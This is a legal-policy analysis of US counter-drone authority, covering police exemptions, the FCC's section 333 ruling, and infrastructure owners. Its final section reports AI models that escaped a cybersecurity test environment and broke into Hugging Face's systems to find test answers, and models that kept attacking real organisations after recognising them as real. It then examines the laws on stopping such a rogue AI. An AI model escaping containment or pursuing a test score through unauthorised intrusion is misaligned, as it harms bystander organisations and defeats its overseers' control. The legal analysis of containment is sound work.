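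The temporary authority covers only products on the list of specific systems, but the interim rule lets police use unlisted products while a category has no entries. An agency that bought an unlisted jammer could therefore satisfy the Justice and Homeland Security Departments and still need its own authorization from the FCC to switch it on.

The authority expires around 29 December 2026, and no renewal had appeared by 5 December. If it lapses, police could still decode drone signals and use nets, but they could not lawfully jam without other permission from the FCC. The FCC's rules limit each temporary grant to 180 days. The police exemption lasts until the end of 2031, so police would need either about ten more grants to cover the rest of that period or a permanent arrangement. The interim rule commits the two departments to work with the FCC on standing authorizations.

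### How the FCC got around section 333

The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) concluded that section 333 does not bind federal agencies at all. The section says that no "person" may interfere, and courts presume that this word does not include the federal government unless Congress shows otherwise. The Communications Act defines a person as an individual, partnership, company, trust or similar body, and does not mention government. Congress also knew when it passed section 333 in 1990 that the military used jammers, since a Senate report had discussed them in 1968.

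In 1994, the Office of Legal Counsel had declined to apply a similar presumption to the Aircraft Sabotage Act. The results are compatible because Congress meant that Act to restrain governments too, while it had repeatedly kept federal radio stations outside the FCC's control.

Unlike federal radio stations, those of state and local governments are regulated by the FCC, which warned in 2014 that police could not use jammers. The ruling accepted that section 333 still covers state and local governments. It then considered derivative immunity, a doctrine under which someone who carries out the federal government's work can share its protection from liability. The Supreme Court has held that the government's agent is liable only if the agent exceeded its authority or the government could not validly grant that authority.

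The FCC found that the conditions Congress attached to the powers it gave police created a close enough relationship with the federal government. Officers need federal training and federally approved equipment, must report to federal officials within 48 hours, and face federal audits and penalties. The FCC therefore concluded that police who follow those conditions are exempt from liability under section 333.

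This removed the need to decide whether Congress had already created an implied exception. Section 124n expressly lets police interfere with the radio communications that control a drone. Courts are reluctant to find that one law has implicitly repealed part of another, but they follow the later law when the two truly conflict.

### CTIA's objection

CTIA, the wireless industry's association, filed its petitions for reconsideration on 3 August. Davis Wright Tremaine reported two main legal arguments against the ruling on police. The first is that Congress chose which laws to lift and left section 333 in place, so the FCC could not lift it. The second is that derivative immunity protects only those who act on the government's behalf, whereas the interim rule describes police as acting independently.

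The argument about immunity is strong. A contractor who builds a dam for the government does the government's work, but a police chief who protects a parade chooses the event, assigns the officers and decides when to act. Federal training, approved equipment and reporting duties do not make the chief a federal agent, just as they do not make an airline pilot one. The rule distinguishes police who use their own power from local officers whom the FBI has deputized, and only the deputized officers are clearly working for the federal government.

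The implied exception, which the FCC left undecided, seems to be a stronger legal basis. CTIA can reply that Congress could have added section 333 to its list of laws. But under that reading, the express power to jam would have little effect whenever the drone's controller was an authorized station, and the ruling effectively assumed that most controllers would be.

But an implied exception would protect police only for interference with the drone, and CTIA is mainly worried about interference with other signals. It asked the FCC to make police jamming secondary to licensed services, so police would not be allowed to cause harmful interference to a phone network. It also wanted a contact who could order a jammer turned off, and a requirement that police notify, coordinate with or get approval from affected networks before jamming. At a minimum, it proposed starting with a closely monitored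 pilot programme.

The temporary order contains none of these protections. It requires police to follow the Act, the interim rule and any operating restrictions on the equipment list. Phone users' protection therefore depends largely on the tests federal agencies run before listing a product. The list is on an FBI portal for law enforcement, intelligence and military personnel, so a phone company presumably cannot look up which jammers police may use near its masts. CTIA's request for advance notice seems reasonable for a fair or a concert, since police must already tell the FBI 30 days ahead.

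The FCC asked for responses to the petitions by 14 September and replies by 29 September. It had not published a decision by early December. The FCC could add CTIA's conditions if it renews the temporary authority, without changing its view of section 333. If it instead withdrew the ruling on immunity, police would have to argue the implied exception in court.

### How many agencies can use the power

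By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is fewer agencies than there are states, and an average of fewer than two officers per agency. Because a certified operator must personally stop the drone, an agency with only one cannot cover two venues at once or run a second shift. The centre had given priority to cities hosting World Cup matches, so other places probably had even less cover.

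The federal effort is much larger. Liam McKenna, a senior FAA official, said the agency had approved more than 1,000 coordinations with the Pentagon and Homeland Security on counter-drone deployments (Shepardson, 2026, *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*).

On 6 October, 29 governors from both parties asked the attorney general, the defence secretary and the FBI director for more training places. Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, reported that they also wanted regional courses to reduce travel and staffing problems, a full curriculum for prison staff, and better access for the National Guard. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, called the single training site an "unnecessary bottleneck".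 The interim rule already lets the attorney general approve other sites, as long as the FBI's centre keeps control of the curriculum. The Chamber wanted the final rule to require more sites, or at least a plan for expansion.

Money could also be an obstacle. The online course is free, but a small police department may struggle to spare an officer for two weeks in Alabama. Congress let police use two existing federal grant programmes to buy and operate approved equipment. Homeland Security runs a third programme for counter-drone work, but none of this funding adds places at the FBI's centre.

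### The World Cup and the first report to Congress

The 2026 World Cup came too early to test the new police power properly. The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July, and the interim rule took effect on 1 July. By 20 June, Homeland Security and the FBI had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the US venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). An agency that gave the normal 30 days' notice on the day the rule took effect could not have started a mitigation operation until 31 July, twelve days after the final.

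Local officers who stopped drones at the tournament therefore probably did so as part of FBI task forces. HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026) describes this as the older way for police to join counter-drone operations. The FBI deputizes the officers, who then act under the federal exemption and follow separate federal guidance. The 700 or more drones seized during the tournament are thus poor evidence of how well police use their own power.

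Better evidence may come from the attorney general's first report to Congress on police operations, due by 18 December 2026. It must list the certified agencies and the approved technologies, describe how often, where and why officers deployed to stop drones, and identify any aviation safety incidents they caused. The main report must be unclassified, but the U.S. Code allows a classified annex and does not require publication. Congress also asked for a judgement on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure from drones. If they cannot, the attorney general must recommend how to extend counter-drone powers to its owners.

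## Who still has no authority to stop a drone

Every exemption described so far belongs to a government agency. The owner of a refinery, stadium or farm has no exemption and may not jam, take over or shoot down a drone flying over the property. The table shows what the main groups without an exemption could legally do in December 2026.

| Who | What they may do themselves | Who may stop the drone for them |
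|---|---|---|
| Airport operator | Watch by camera, microphone or licensed radar | Certified police, including the airport's own; federal officers; the FAA during a test |
| Stadium owner | The same, and seek flight restrictions if eligible | Certified police; federal teams |
| Power or chemical company | The same, and seek flight restrictions if eligible | Certified police; federal officers |
| Company running a state or local prison | Watch by camera, microphone or licensed radar | Certified police or public correctional officers |
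| Ordinary landowner | Photograph the drone and call the police | Certified police, if there is a credible threat |

### What owners can do for themselves

*Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act*, by the consultancy Guidepost Solutions, advises infrastructure owners to install radio sensors and cameras and pass the data to certified police. The advice is sensible for cameras, but radio sensors that decode a drone's signals are riskier because owners have no exemption from the surveillance laws.

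An owner can also seek a ban on drone flights over a site. Under the U.S. Code, an eligible applicant can ask the FAA to bar drones temporarily over certain large public gatherings, and the FAA can refuse only on listed grounds, such as a danger to aviation. In 2026 the FAA proposed a similar process for critical infrastructure. FDD (2026), a national security research institute, supported the idea but objected to the "unnecessarily high and poorly defined burden of proof" on owners. It argued that owners would have to demonstrate vulnerabilities that Congress and the security agencies already recognize.

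A flight restriction over a site doesn't authorize the site's owner to stop a drone. But it keeps law-abiding pilots away, which makes any drone that still flies there more suspicious. A breach of the restriction can also help a police officer establish a credible threat.

Airports are in a better position than most private sites. The SAFER SKIES Act does not name them, but AAAE noted that they have traditionally counted as critical infrastructure, which police may protect. An airport with its own police department can send officers for training, while one that uses a security company must depend on the local police. A task force on drones near airports had requested roughly this arrangement in its final report, covered in Defense Daily's *Local Law Enforcers Need Authorities to Mitigate Drone Threats Near Airports*, which called on Congress to give state and local police the power to stop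 drones.

Stadium owners may eventually be able to pay for federal protection. Congress told Homeland Security and Justice to plan a way to reimburse federal agencies that guard non-federal events. But AAAE pointed out that the Act seems to require the departments only to write the plan, not to carry it out.

The Department of Energy's exemption covers the nuclear weapons complex, not commercial nuclear power stations. A company that runs a reactor therefore depends on the police or federal officers to stop a drone, as any other power company does.

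The SAFER SKIES Act leaves unclear whether private prison companies may stop drones. One definition in the Act counts a company that runs a state or local prison as a "correctional agency", but it applies only to the part on rules, training and audits. Section 124n itself gives the authority to "officers and employees" of state, local, tribal and territorial agencies. The interim rule seems to exclude the companies, since the Congressional Research Service reports that officers and employees can obtain certificates "but not contractors".

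A federal contractor's guard at a federal detention centre could now jam a drone with permission from Homeland Security or Justice, but a guard employed by the same company at a state prison could not.

Ordinary landowners have the fewest options. The Aircraft Sabotage Act has no exception for people whose own garden a drone is hovering over, so firing a shotgun at it could be a federal crime. If the drone was about to hurt someone, the landowner could argue defence of others, which the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1994 for American officers. That argument would not work if the drone was only filming the garden. Even a certified police officer might not be allowed to act against such a drone, because officers need a credible threat.

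### Federal bodies that asked for their own exemptions

In April 2022 the executive branch asked Congress to adopt its *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal*, which would have renewed the Homeland Security and Justice exemption, widened Defense's, given new powers to four other federal bodies, and also benefited private owners.

| Body | What the proposal sought | Position in December 2026 |
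|---|---|---|
| CIA | All six actions, at a small number of sites | Almost certainly has an exemption |
| State Department | All six actions | Apparently still has none |
| NASA | Detection and tracking only | Apparently still has none |
| FAA | Fines for non-federal users whose equipment endangers aviation | Has only a separate exemption for testing |
| Owners of airports and critical infrastructure | Detection and tracking only | Have none |

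The CIA wanted protection mainly from foreign intelligence services that might use drones to watch its staff and buildings. It already owned counter-drone equipment but needed permission to use it. It named its headquarters and planned to list other sites in a classified annex. It expected to interfere with a drone only if there was an imminent physical threat or a danger to national security.

The request took more than three years to make progress. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) described a clause that would let CIA personnel detect and respond to drones. Congress passed that year's intelligence act as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which has a section on improving the security of CIA installations. That section is the most likely place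 for the new power. The strongest evidence that the CIA now has this power is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which describes a clause that "extends the CIA's authority" against drones to match other agencies' powers, and the word "extends" suggests that the authority already exists.

The State Department hosted three to five diplomatic summits or conferences a year that fell below the top federal security rating, and its Diplomatic Security agents ran more than 200 protective operations a year. The agents had seen suspected drones near the people they guarded, but they had no exemption from the criminal laws that restrict stopping a drone.

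Representatives Cory Mills and Michael McCaul took up the request in February 2025 with H.R. 1386, *To establish a Department of State Domestic Protection Mission* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The 2022 text would have waived all of title 18, and the department said this would save it from analysing each provision. The bill instead listed the same six laws as section 124n and added section 705 of the Communications Act, which restricts intercepting and disclosing radio messages. It also covered trained contractors and would have expired after seven years.

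The bill went to four House committees, but Congress does not appear to have enacted it. The State Department was also missing from the November 2026 agreement between the FAA and the departments that develop counter-drone systems. This is weak evidence that the department lacks authority, since the CIA was missing too.

NASA asked for less authority because it wanted only to find drones, not to stop them. On 27 October 2019, security police at Kennedy Space Center saw and heard two drones in the landing zone of the X-37B, a military space plane on a highly classified mission. NASA argued that tracking equipment would help its officers find the pilot and resolve the problem without jamming. It also warned that without the equipment it might cancel launches more readily, at great cost. The November agreement did not include NASA either.

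These bodies may need their own exemptions less than they did in 2022. Congress widened section 124n in December 2025, and a Diplomatic Security agent could now plausibly work under it while on loan to Homeland Security or Justice, or as a deputy. But the agent would then depend on another department's permission, equipment and priorities.

### The FAA's exemption for tests

Congress gave the FAA a small exemption, 49 U.S.C. 44810(g), in October 2018. It applies to a programme for testing counter-drone equipment at five airports and, since May 2024, at any other location the FAA chooses. During the tests the FAA must use the equipment against unauthorized drones that endanger aviation, so an airport hosting a test gets some protection.

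The clause is carelessly drafted. It waives the aircraft piracy law, the Aircraft Sabotage Act, the Wiretap Act and the Pen/Trap statute, but it cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as section 1031 of title 18, which is the law on major fraud against the United States. A court would probably correct the number, because the clause also names the Act. The clause omits the satellite-interference law, which a court could not so easily add, so a test that jams GPS may not be exempt from that law.

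The FAA may not delegate its power under section 44810 to an airport. Once equipment has passed testing and the FAA has allowed its use, an airport may apply for a federal grant to buy it, but the section does not exempt airport staff who switch on a jammer. The section expires on 30 September 2028.

The U.S. House of Representatives' August 2025 bill, the *Counter-UAS Authority Security, Safety, and Reauthorization Act* (2025), would have replaced this with a full exemption for the FAA, and it cited the correct computer-crime section. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024) had recommended an earlier bill of the same name. Larsen was probably referring to this work when he complained that the White House had displaced it with the SAFER SKIES Act.

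The FAA also asked for fines of up to $25,000 for each violation by a non-federal user whose equipment interfered with aviation, but it seems not to have gotten them. The fine that Congress enacted in 2025 applies only to people and agencies already authorized under section 124n. A landowner with an illegal jammer would face FCC enforcement and perhaps criminal prosecution, but not that fine.

### The case for letting owners act

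A site's owners and guards are often the first to see a drone. If a refinery's radar detects one two miles away, approaching at 40 miles an hour, it will arrive in three minutes. The guards can call the police, but the police can respond in time only if a certified officer with approved equipment is already nearby. Few officers have the training, and the police cannot station one at every refinery. FDD argues that incidents at electrical substations and military installations have made the threat "no longer abstract", and that more autonomous drones will be harder to detect and defeat.

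The 2022 proposal would have let owners of airports and critical infrastructure use equipment from a federal list to intercept the signals that control a drone, but not jam the drone or take it over. Police would have gained the same detection power, and a trial would have let at most 12 new agencies a year stop drones as well. Congress eventually gave the power to detect and stop drones to any police agency that completes the training. It gave owners no new authority, so the refinery's guards still can't read the serial number of a drone above the storage tanks without legal risk.

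Some owners might get help through deputization, since section 124n does not expressly exclude a power company's guards. But a department that deputized them would be answerable for their actions and would have to be willing to treat guarding a private plant as a federal duty. Deputization looks more practical for a few critical sites than for thousands of stadiums and factories.

### The case against

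The FAA made the safety case against wider powers in the same 2022 document, warning that jammers can disrupt navigation and communications for other aircraft, ships and vehicles, and that a disabled drone can hit another aircraft or people below. The second danger is a particular problem for the owners with the best claim to protection, because a drone stopped above a stadium may fall into the crowd and one stopped above a chemical plant may fall onto a tank.

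The FAA was also uneasy about detection, because some products combine it with jamming. An owner authorized only to detect might switch on the jammer "either intentionally or unintentionally". The government could largely solve this by keeping combined products off the owners' list. The interference problem is harder, because private guards would add many more jammers in the places where people use their phones, and the wireless industry already objects to jamming by trained police.

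Another reason for caution is that private guards might target the wrong object. Border officers reportedly fired a laser at a party balloon near El Paso, and guards would have less access to flight plans and intelligence than those officers. Guards might be better at recognizing drones that belong to their site's maintenance crews, but that would not help them identify a stranger's drone.

Civil-liberties groups have focused on surveillance. CDT's objection to waiving all of title 18 applies to the 2022 proposal's clauses for government agencies, but the clause for owners would have waived only the computer-crime, satellite-interference, Wiretap and Pen/Trap laws. The ACLU's older objection, that an exemption allows interception without a warrant, applies more strongly to owners. A company could record the position of any journalist or union organizer who flew a drone near its factory.

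Supporters can reply that owners have no warrant procedure to bypass, since even the Wiretap Act's emergency procedure is only for law enforcement. That is why owners would need an act of Congress, but the danger of abuse remains. The First and Fourth Amendments generally restrain governments, not companies, so they would not protect the journalist.

The 2022 proposal included safeguards against this problem. It would have required owners to handle intercepted signals consistently with both amendments, adopt a written privacy policy and normally delete records within 180 days. It would also have exempted details of the equipment and procedures from state public-records laws, making it harder for outsiders to check whether owners complied. The House bill of 2025 was stricter on records held by Homeland Security and Justice, which would have had to delete intercepted signals immediately after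 stopping a drone, or within 90 days if they needed them for a prosecution or lawsuit. The bill would also have barred the departments from acting until the FAA had found that aviation would be safe or that they could reduce the danger enough.

The case for letting owners detect drones is much stronger than the case for letting them jam. A receiver that transmits nothing cannot bring down an aircraft or block an ambulance's radio. The main danger is misuse of the data, which deletion rules and audits can reduce. Detection would not stop a drone three minutes away from a refinery, but it would give the police a better chance of finding the pilot.

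### The report on infrastructure owners

The 2018 law required Homeland Security to assess, within a year, the drone threat to critical infrastructure and large airports, and the procedures and resources available to their owners. The SAFER SKIES Act goes further by requiring the attorney general's first report on police operations to recommend "how to expand" counter-drone powers to owners if police cannot fully protect critical infrastructure. That report is due by 18 December 2026, and no public version seems to have come out as of 5 December.

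The wording in the U.S. Code makes a recommendation to expand the powers likely. An honest assessment would probably find that police cannot fully protect every substation and pipeline, certainly not after five months under the interim rule. The attorney general must then recommend how to expand the powers, without being required to consider whether expansion would be wise. The recommendation could still be modest, such as detection only or a trial at a few high-risk plants, and owners would gain no power until Congress passed another law.

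## Which laws restrict action against a rogue AI

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that several of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test. Nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face, so they fit the definition of a rogue AI.

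Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. These models are a weaker example of rogue AI, because Anthropic had asked them to break into a target and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. But in four of the runs, the model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

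The law does not seem to have slowed the response to either set of intrusions. The bigger problem was that people didn't know what was happening. OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the intrusion until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's earliest intrusions dated from April, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them.

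Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company noticed an intruder and responded on its own systems. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police. A company needs no exemption for any of this, since it is authorized to use its own computers. The one obstacle Hugging Face reported came from private rules. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

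The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as lawyers generally read it, bars victims from hacking their attackers (Stener 2026, *Delegating Hacking Back*), so Hugging Face could not lawfully have traced the intruder to its source and shut it down there. Federal prosecutors have never charged a victim for hacking back, but Congress declined to legalize the practice in 2017 and again in 2019. Hacking back can also harm bystanders. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's models had used four accounts on four other services, one of them as a relay, so a victim who traced the attack might have struck an innocent company first.

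### One rogue AI on four servers

Suppose that copies of a rogue AI are running in four places: on its developer's own server, on a rented cloud machine, on a hospital computer that the AI has hijacked, and on a server abroad. The table shows who may stop each copy.

| Where the copy runs | Who may stop it at once | What happens without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's server | The developer | Police generally need a warrant; a victim can ask a court for an injunction |
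| Rented cloud machine | The cloud company, or the customer renting the machine | Police generally need a warrant; the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars the developer from breaking in |
| Hospital's computer | The hospital, and anyone it lets in | Police generally need a warrant; the Act bars private rescuers |
| Server abroad | The server's owner, or the local authorities | American agents may break local law; the Act also bars private Americans |

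The easiest case is a rogue AI running on its developer's own server. OpenAI needed nobody's permission when it deactivated the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. A developer that refused to act would be harder to deal with, because Congress has not given any agency a specific power to order an AI system switched off. Police would have to persuade a judge that the server held evidence of a crime or was property used to commit one. A victim could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and ask for an injunction, but a lawsuit may be too slow.

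A developer may own an AI but not the computer it runs on. During the July incident, OpenAI's models took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal could have disconnected the machine, and the customer could have shut down the application. OpenAI could not lawfully have broken in, even to remove its own model, because owning a program does not include the right to enter every computer that runs it.

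Sending the AI a remote command to stop could be risky for the same reason. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 decision in which a federal court let a computer-crime claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote update had caused unintended damage. A developer could reduce this risk by getting customers' consent in advance, but that would not cover the hospital, which never agreed to run the AI.

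A recent case strengthens the cloud company's position. In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that the AI company Perplexity had broken the Act by sending its shopping agent into Amazon's systems after Amazon told Perplexity to stop, even though Amazon's customers had agreed to the agent's use. The appeals court has paused the order while it considers the case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). If the ruling survives, a platform could bar an AI agent even when a customer wants to use it.

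The hospital may unplug its computer or invite the police, the developer or a security firm to deal with it. Its consent makes their access authorized. But someone at the hospital has to know about the problem and respond when contacted. By 30 July Anthropic had reached only two of its three victims. A security firm that accessed the computer without permission and deliberately disabled it could face the ten-year maximum sentence, because possible interference with medical care is one of the harms that trigger it.

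### Why police are better placed than they were with drones

Deleting an AI from a server does not break the aircraft laws, which have no general exception for police. The main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its law-enforcement exception, section 1030(f), applies only when police have legal authority from another source. A warrant can provide that authority, although warrants were little use against drones.

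The warrant rules became much more useful for this purpose in December 2016. Until then, a federal magistrate judge could usually authorize a search only within their own district, which was a problem when investigators did not know where a computer was. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) linked the change to the growing number of people who disguise their location online.

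Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets a judge approve a remote search if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if agents are investigating criminal damage to protected computers in five or more districts. A rogue AI that hid its location or spread across several states would probably meet one of these conditions. If agents know that the only hijacked computer is in a particular hospital, a judge in that district can issue an ordinary warrant.

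According to the ACLU's comments, Orin Kerr, a law professor on the committee that considered the change, proposed a narrower rule that covered only computers whose location investigators could not reasonably find. Under Kerr's version, agents cleaning up computers at known locations in eight districts would probably have needed a separate warrant in each district.

Rule 41 lets agents "search" a computer and "seize or copy" information on it. It does not mention deleting a program or changing a computer's settings, but judges have approved both. According to the Justice Department, the FBI changed the firewall rules on private routers and temporarily collected routing information in one operation against Russian military hackers. The department also says that the FBI reset routers in more than 23 states in April 2026, and that their owners could undo the changes. These approvals are useful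 but not very strong precedents, because judges normally grant warrants without hearing from the computers' owners.

### What the malware removals show about speed

The FBI's removals of malicious software are the closest existing model for deleting a rogue AI from private computers.

| Target | US computers reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email servers, 2021 | Hundreds | 38 days from Microsoft's public warning to the requested start of the warrant |
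| Emotet, 2021 | About 2,000 | 24 days, with thousands still to reach |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 | More than four months of warrants, ending about 16 months after a security firm found the control server |

In the first operation, hackers had left small programs on email servers so they could return whenever they liked. Microsoft announced the problem on 2 March 2021. Many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds were still infected at the end of the month. The FBI asked to begin work on 9 April. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) describes a narrow request. It identified the address of each malicious program and covered only servers in the United States, for 14 days. Agents could copy and delete those programs but not otherwise change how the servers worked. They could also wait up to 30 days before telling the owners.

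Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. The Justice Department (2021) reported that between 26 January and 19 February 2021, about 2,000 American computers received a file from law enforcement under a series of warrants, but thousands of others known to have been infected did not.

The operation against PlugX, malware that hackers backed by China had used since at least 2014, took longest. Courthouse News reported that Sekoia, a French security company, found in September 2023 a server that controlled the malware, and that French police had taken over the system by July 2024. The FBI then obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the Justice Department said. It probably needed so many because agents must carry out each warrant within 14 days.

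Judges do not appear to have caused most of these delays. An agent can apply for a warrant by phone, and a judge can allow a search at any hour. Much of the time in 2021 went to letting owners fix their own servers. The FBI also had to find the remaining programs and test its deletion command on its own server. In an emergency, the FBI could give owners less time, but if it skipped the tests, it might crash a hospital's computers.

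The FBI also knew the passwords for the programs on the email servers and could tell them to delete themselves, and PlugX had a built-in command for removing itself. The FBI might have no such password or command for an escaped AI, which could also move between computers. OpenAI's models went from a single part of Hugging Face's system to several groups of servers within about a day. A warrant that lists particular computers would not cover a copy that had moved to another one by the time agents arrived.

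Even a successful removal may not last. The Justice Department warned that the 2021 operation did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. After another operation, it told owners that restarting their routers without further protection would leave them open to reinfection. An AI that still had a copy elsewhere could likewise return.

### A warrant needs a crime

Rule 41 is part of criminal procedure, so agents must connect their search to a crime. This could be difficult if an AI breaks into a hospital's computers and no human intended it to. Offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and no court has decided how to apply that requirement to an AI acting on its own. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) concludes that a crime would be hardest to prove when neither the developer nor the operator could have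 anticipated the intrusion.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could rely on recklessness. A company that removes a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to the outside world may be ignoring an obvious risk. That description of the company's conduct is plausible, but the clause they cite covers reckless damage only when someone has first *intentionally* entered a computer without authorization. A prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended the entry.

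They also cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further instructions. The comparison is more useful against someone who releases an AI on purpose than against a company whose AI escapes, because Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to contain its models.

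To get a warrant, agents need only probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime or property used in one. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it, and investigators could reasonably have suspected a criminal. Five days later, OpenAI had explained what happened, and Hugging Face's chief executive said there had been "no malicious intent", as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a copy had still been running on someone else's computer, the FBI might then have found a warrant harder to get, even though the copy was no less dangerous.

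A June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order cannot remove the intent requirement, because it is part of the statute. Congress could address this by letting judges approve action against a dangerous AI without evidence of a crime.

### Whether an AI can be a trespasser

Police may also want to read the AI's messages, for example to find its other copies. The Wiretap Act's exception for computer trespassers would help if the computer's owner agreed, but the Act defines a trespasser as "a person" who accesses a protected computer without authorization. It defines a person as an individual, a company or similar body, or a government employee or agent, and an AI is none of these.

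The police could argue that the trespasser is the company or individual behind the AI. That argument works well if a criminal sent the AI into the hospital's computer. It is less convincing if the AI escaped, and difficult to establish if nobody knows whose AI it is. The definition of a trespasser also excludes anyone the owner knows to have an existing contract for access to the computer. If the developer is a customer of the cloud company whose machines its AI has entered, the exception might not apply.

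Another exception lets police intercept a communication if one of the parties consents. When an AI sends commands to the hospital's computer, the hospital can plausibly claim to be a party and let the police read them. Its claim is weaker for messages that only pass through its computer on the way to another victim.

The gap is therefore quite narrow, but it would matter in an incident like the one in July, when the models used someone else's account as a relay. The Wiretap Act could protect an AI's messages without giving police the exception they use for human intruders. Congress could fix this by adding automated systems to the definition of a trespasser, without setting aside the whole Act as it did for drones.

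### Limits in the Constitution

A cloud company that finds a rogue AI on its machines may investigate without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind companies acting on their own initiative. That changes if the FBI orders the company to search its customers' files. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that customers who encrypt their data can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy on rented computers, so forcing the provider to give access may be an unconstitutional search. This matters because a rogue AI may be running beside the files of customers who have nothing to do with it.

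Courts let police act without a warrant when waiting would risk serious and immediate harm. An AI interfering with a hospital's ventilators would probably meet that test. An AI that was only copying itself would be a harder case, though it might be more dangerous in the long run. If the emergency justified entering a computer without a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, the FBI could argue that the entry was also "lawfully authorized" under section 1030(f). That argument is reasonable, but an agency that expected to act often would want firmer legal authority.

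The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and to follow a fair process before depriving anyone of property. Deleting the only copy of an advanced model could destroy something extremely valuable, and the developer might demand compensation, but the government would have good precedents. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil facilities in Manila the Army had destroyed to keep them from Japanese forces. In 1908 the Court let Chicago destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, as long as the owner could sue afterwards.

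If agents wiped the hospital's patient records along with the AI, the hospital would have a stronger claim than the developer, since the records were not the danger. Agents could avoid much of the problem by disconnecting the computer and keeping an encrypted copy of what they removed, but they would then have to keep the copy of the AI secure.

### The president's power over communications

A president facing an AI that had spread to thousands of computers might consider closing the networks it was using. The Communications Act gives the president two relevant powers in 47 U.S.C. 606. One allows the government to close radio stations after the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. The other, which Congress added in 1942, covers wire communications and requires a war or threat of war involving the United States.

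The president can close radio facilities in a national emergency, but can close wire facilities only in a war or under threat of war. This makes the law awkward to use against a rogue AI, because data centres depend mostly on cables. An AI's escape from an American laboratory could be a national emergency without being a threat of war in any ordinary sense. The president could then close a phone mast but not the fibre line to the building where the AI was running. If a hostile country had launched the AI, the president would have a better case for closing the line.

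It is also doubtful that a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication. Its network connections probably do, but the servers that run the model mainly compute rather than carry communications. Closing the connections would isolate the AI without deleting it, but would also cut off everyone else who used them. For a single hijacked computer, a warrant or a phone call to the owner would be much more sensible.

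### The server abroad

The copy on the foreign server will be the hardest for American agents to reach lawfully. Section 1030(f) may protect an FBI agent from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but not from the laws of the country where the server is. Rule 41 expressly covers some places outside US court districts, such as American territories and embassies, but not an ordinary server in a foreign city. Private Americans are subject to both countries' laws, because the Act covers foreign computers that affect American commerce.

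Stener cites a warning from the Congressional Research Service that entering a computer abroad may violate foreign law whatever the victim's motive. In 2002, for example, Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent who had copied data from computers in Russia while investigating two hackers. An agent pursuing a rogue AI might also enter a foreign computer without knowing it was abroad, since the remote-search rule covers computers whose location someone has concealed.

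The usual solution is to ask the other country's police. French police led the removal of PlugX. American agencies seized internet domains linked to a network of infected computers called Sality in an operation announced in September 2026, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains hosted in Europe, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. This works with friendly governments that have time to plan. But Sality had been running since 2003, so the operation is weak evidence of how quickly several countries could act against an AI copying itself from one to another.

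### Who would need an exemption

Developers, cloud companies and victims do not need an exemption to stop an AI on their own computers, and neither does anyone who has the owner's permission. An exemption matters only when the owner refuses, can't be found or doesn't answer in time.

Federal police need much less new legal authority against a rogue AI than they needed against drones. They can already enter private computers with a warrant, and judges have let them delete programs there. The most useful additions would be permission to follow an AI to computers the warrant did not list, power to act even if no human has committed a crime, and a clearer right to read an AI's messages with a victim's consent.

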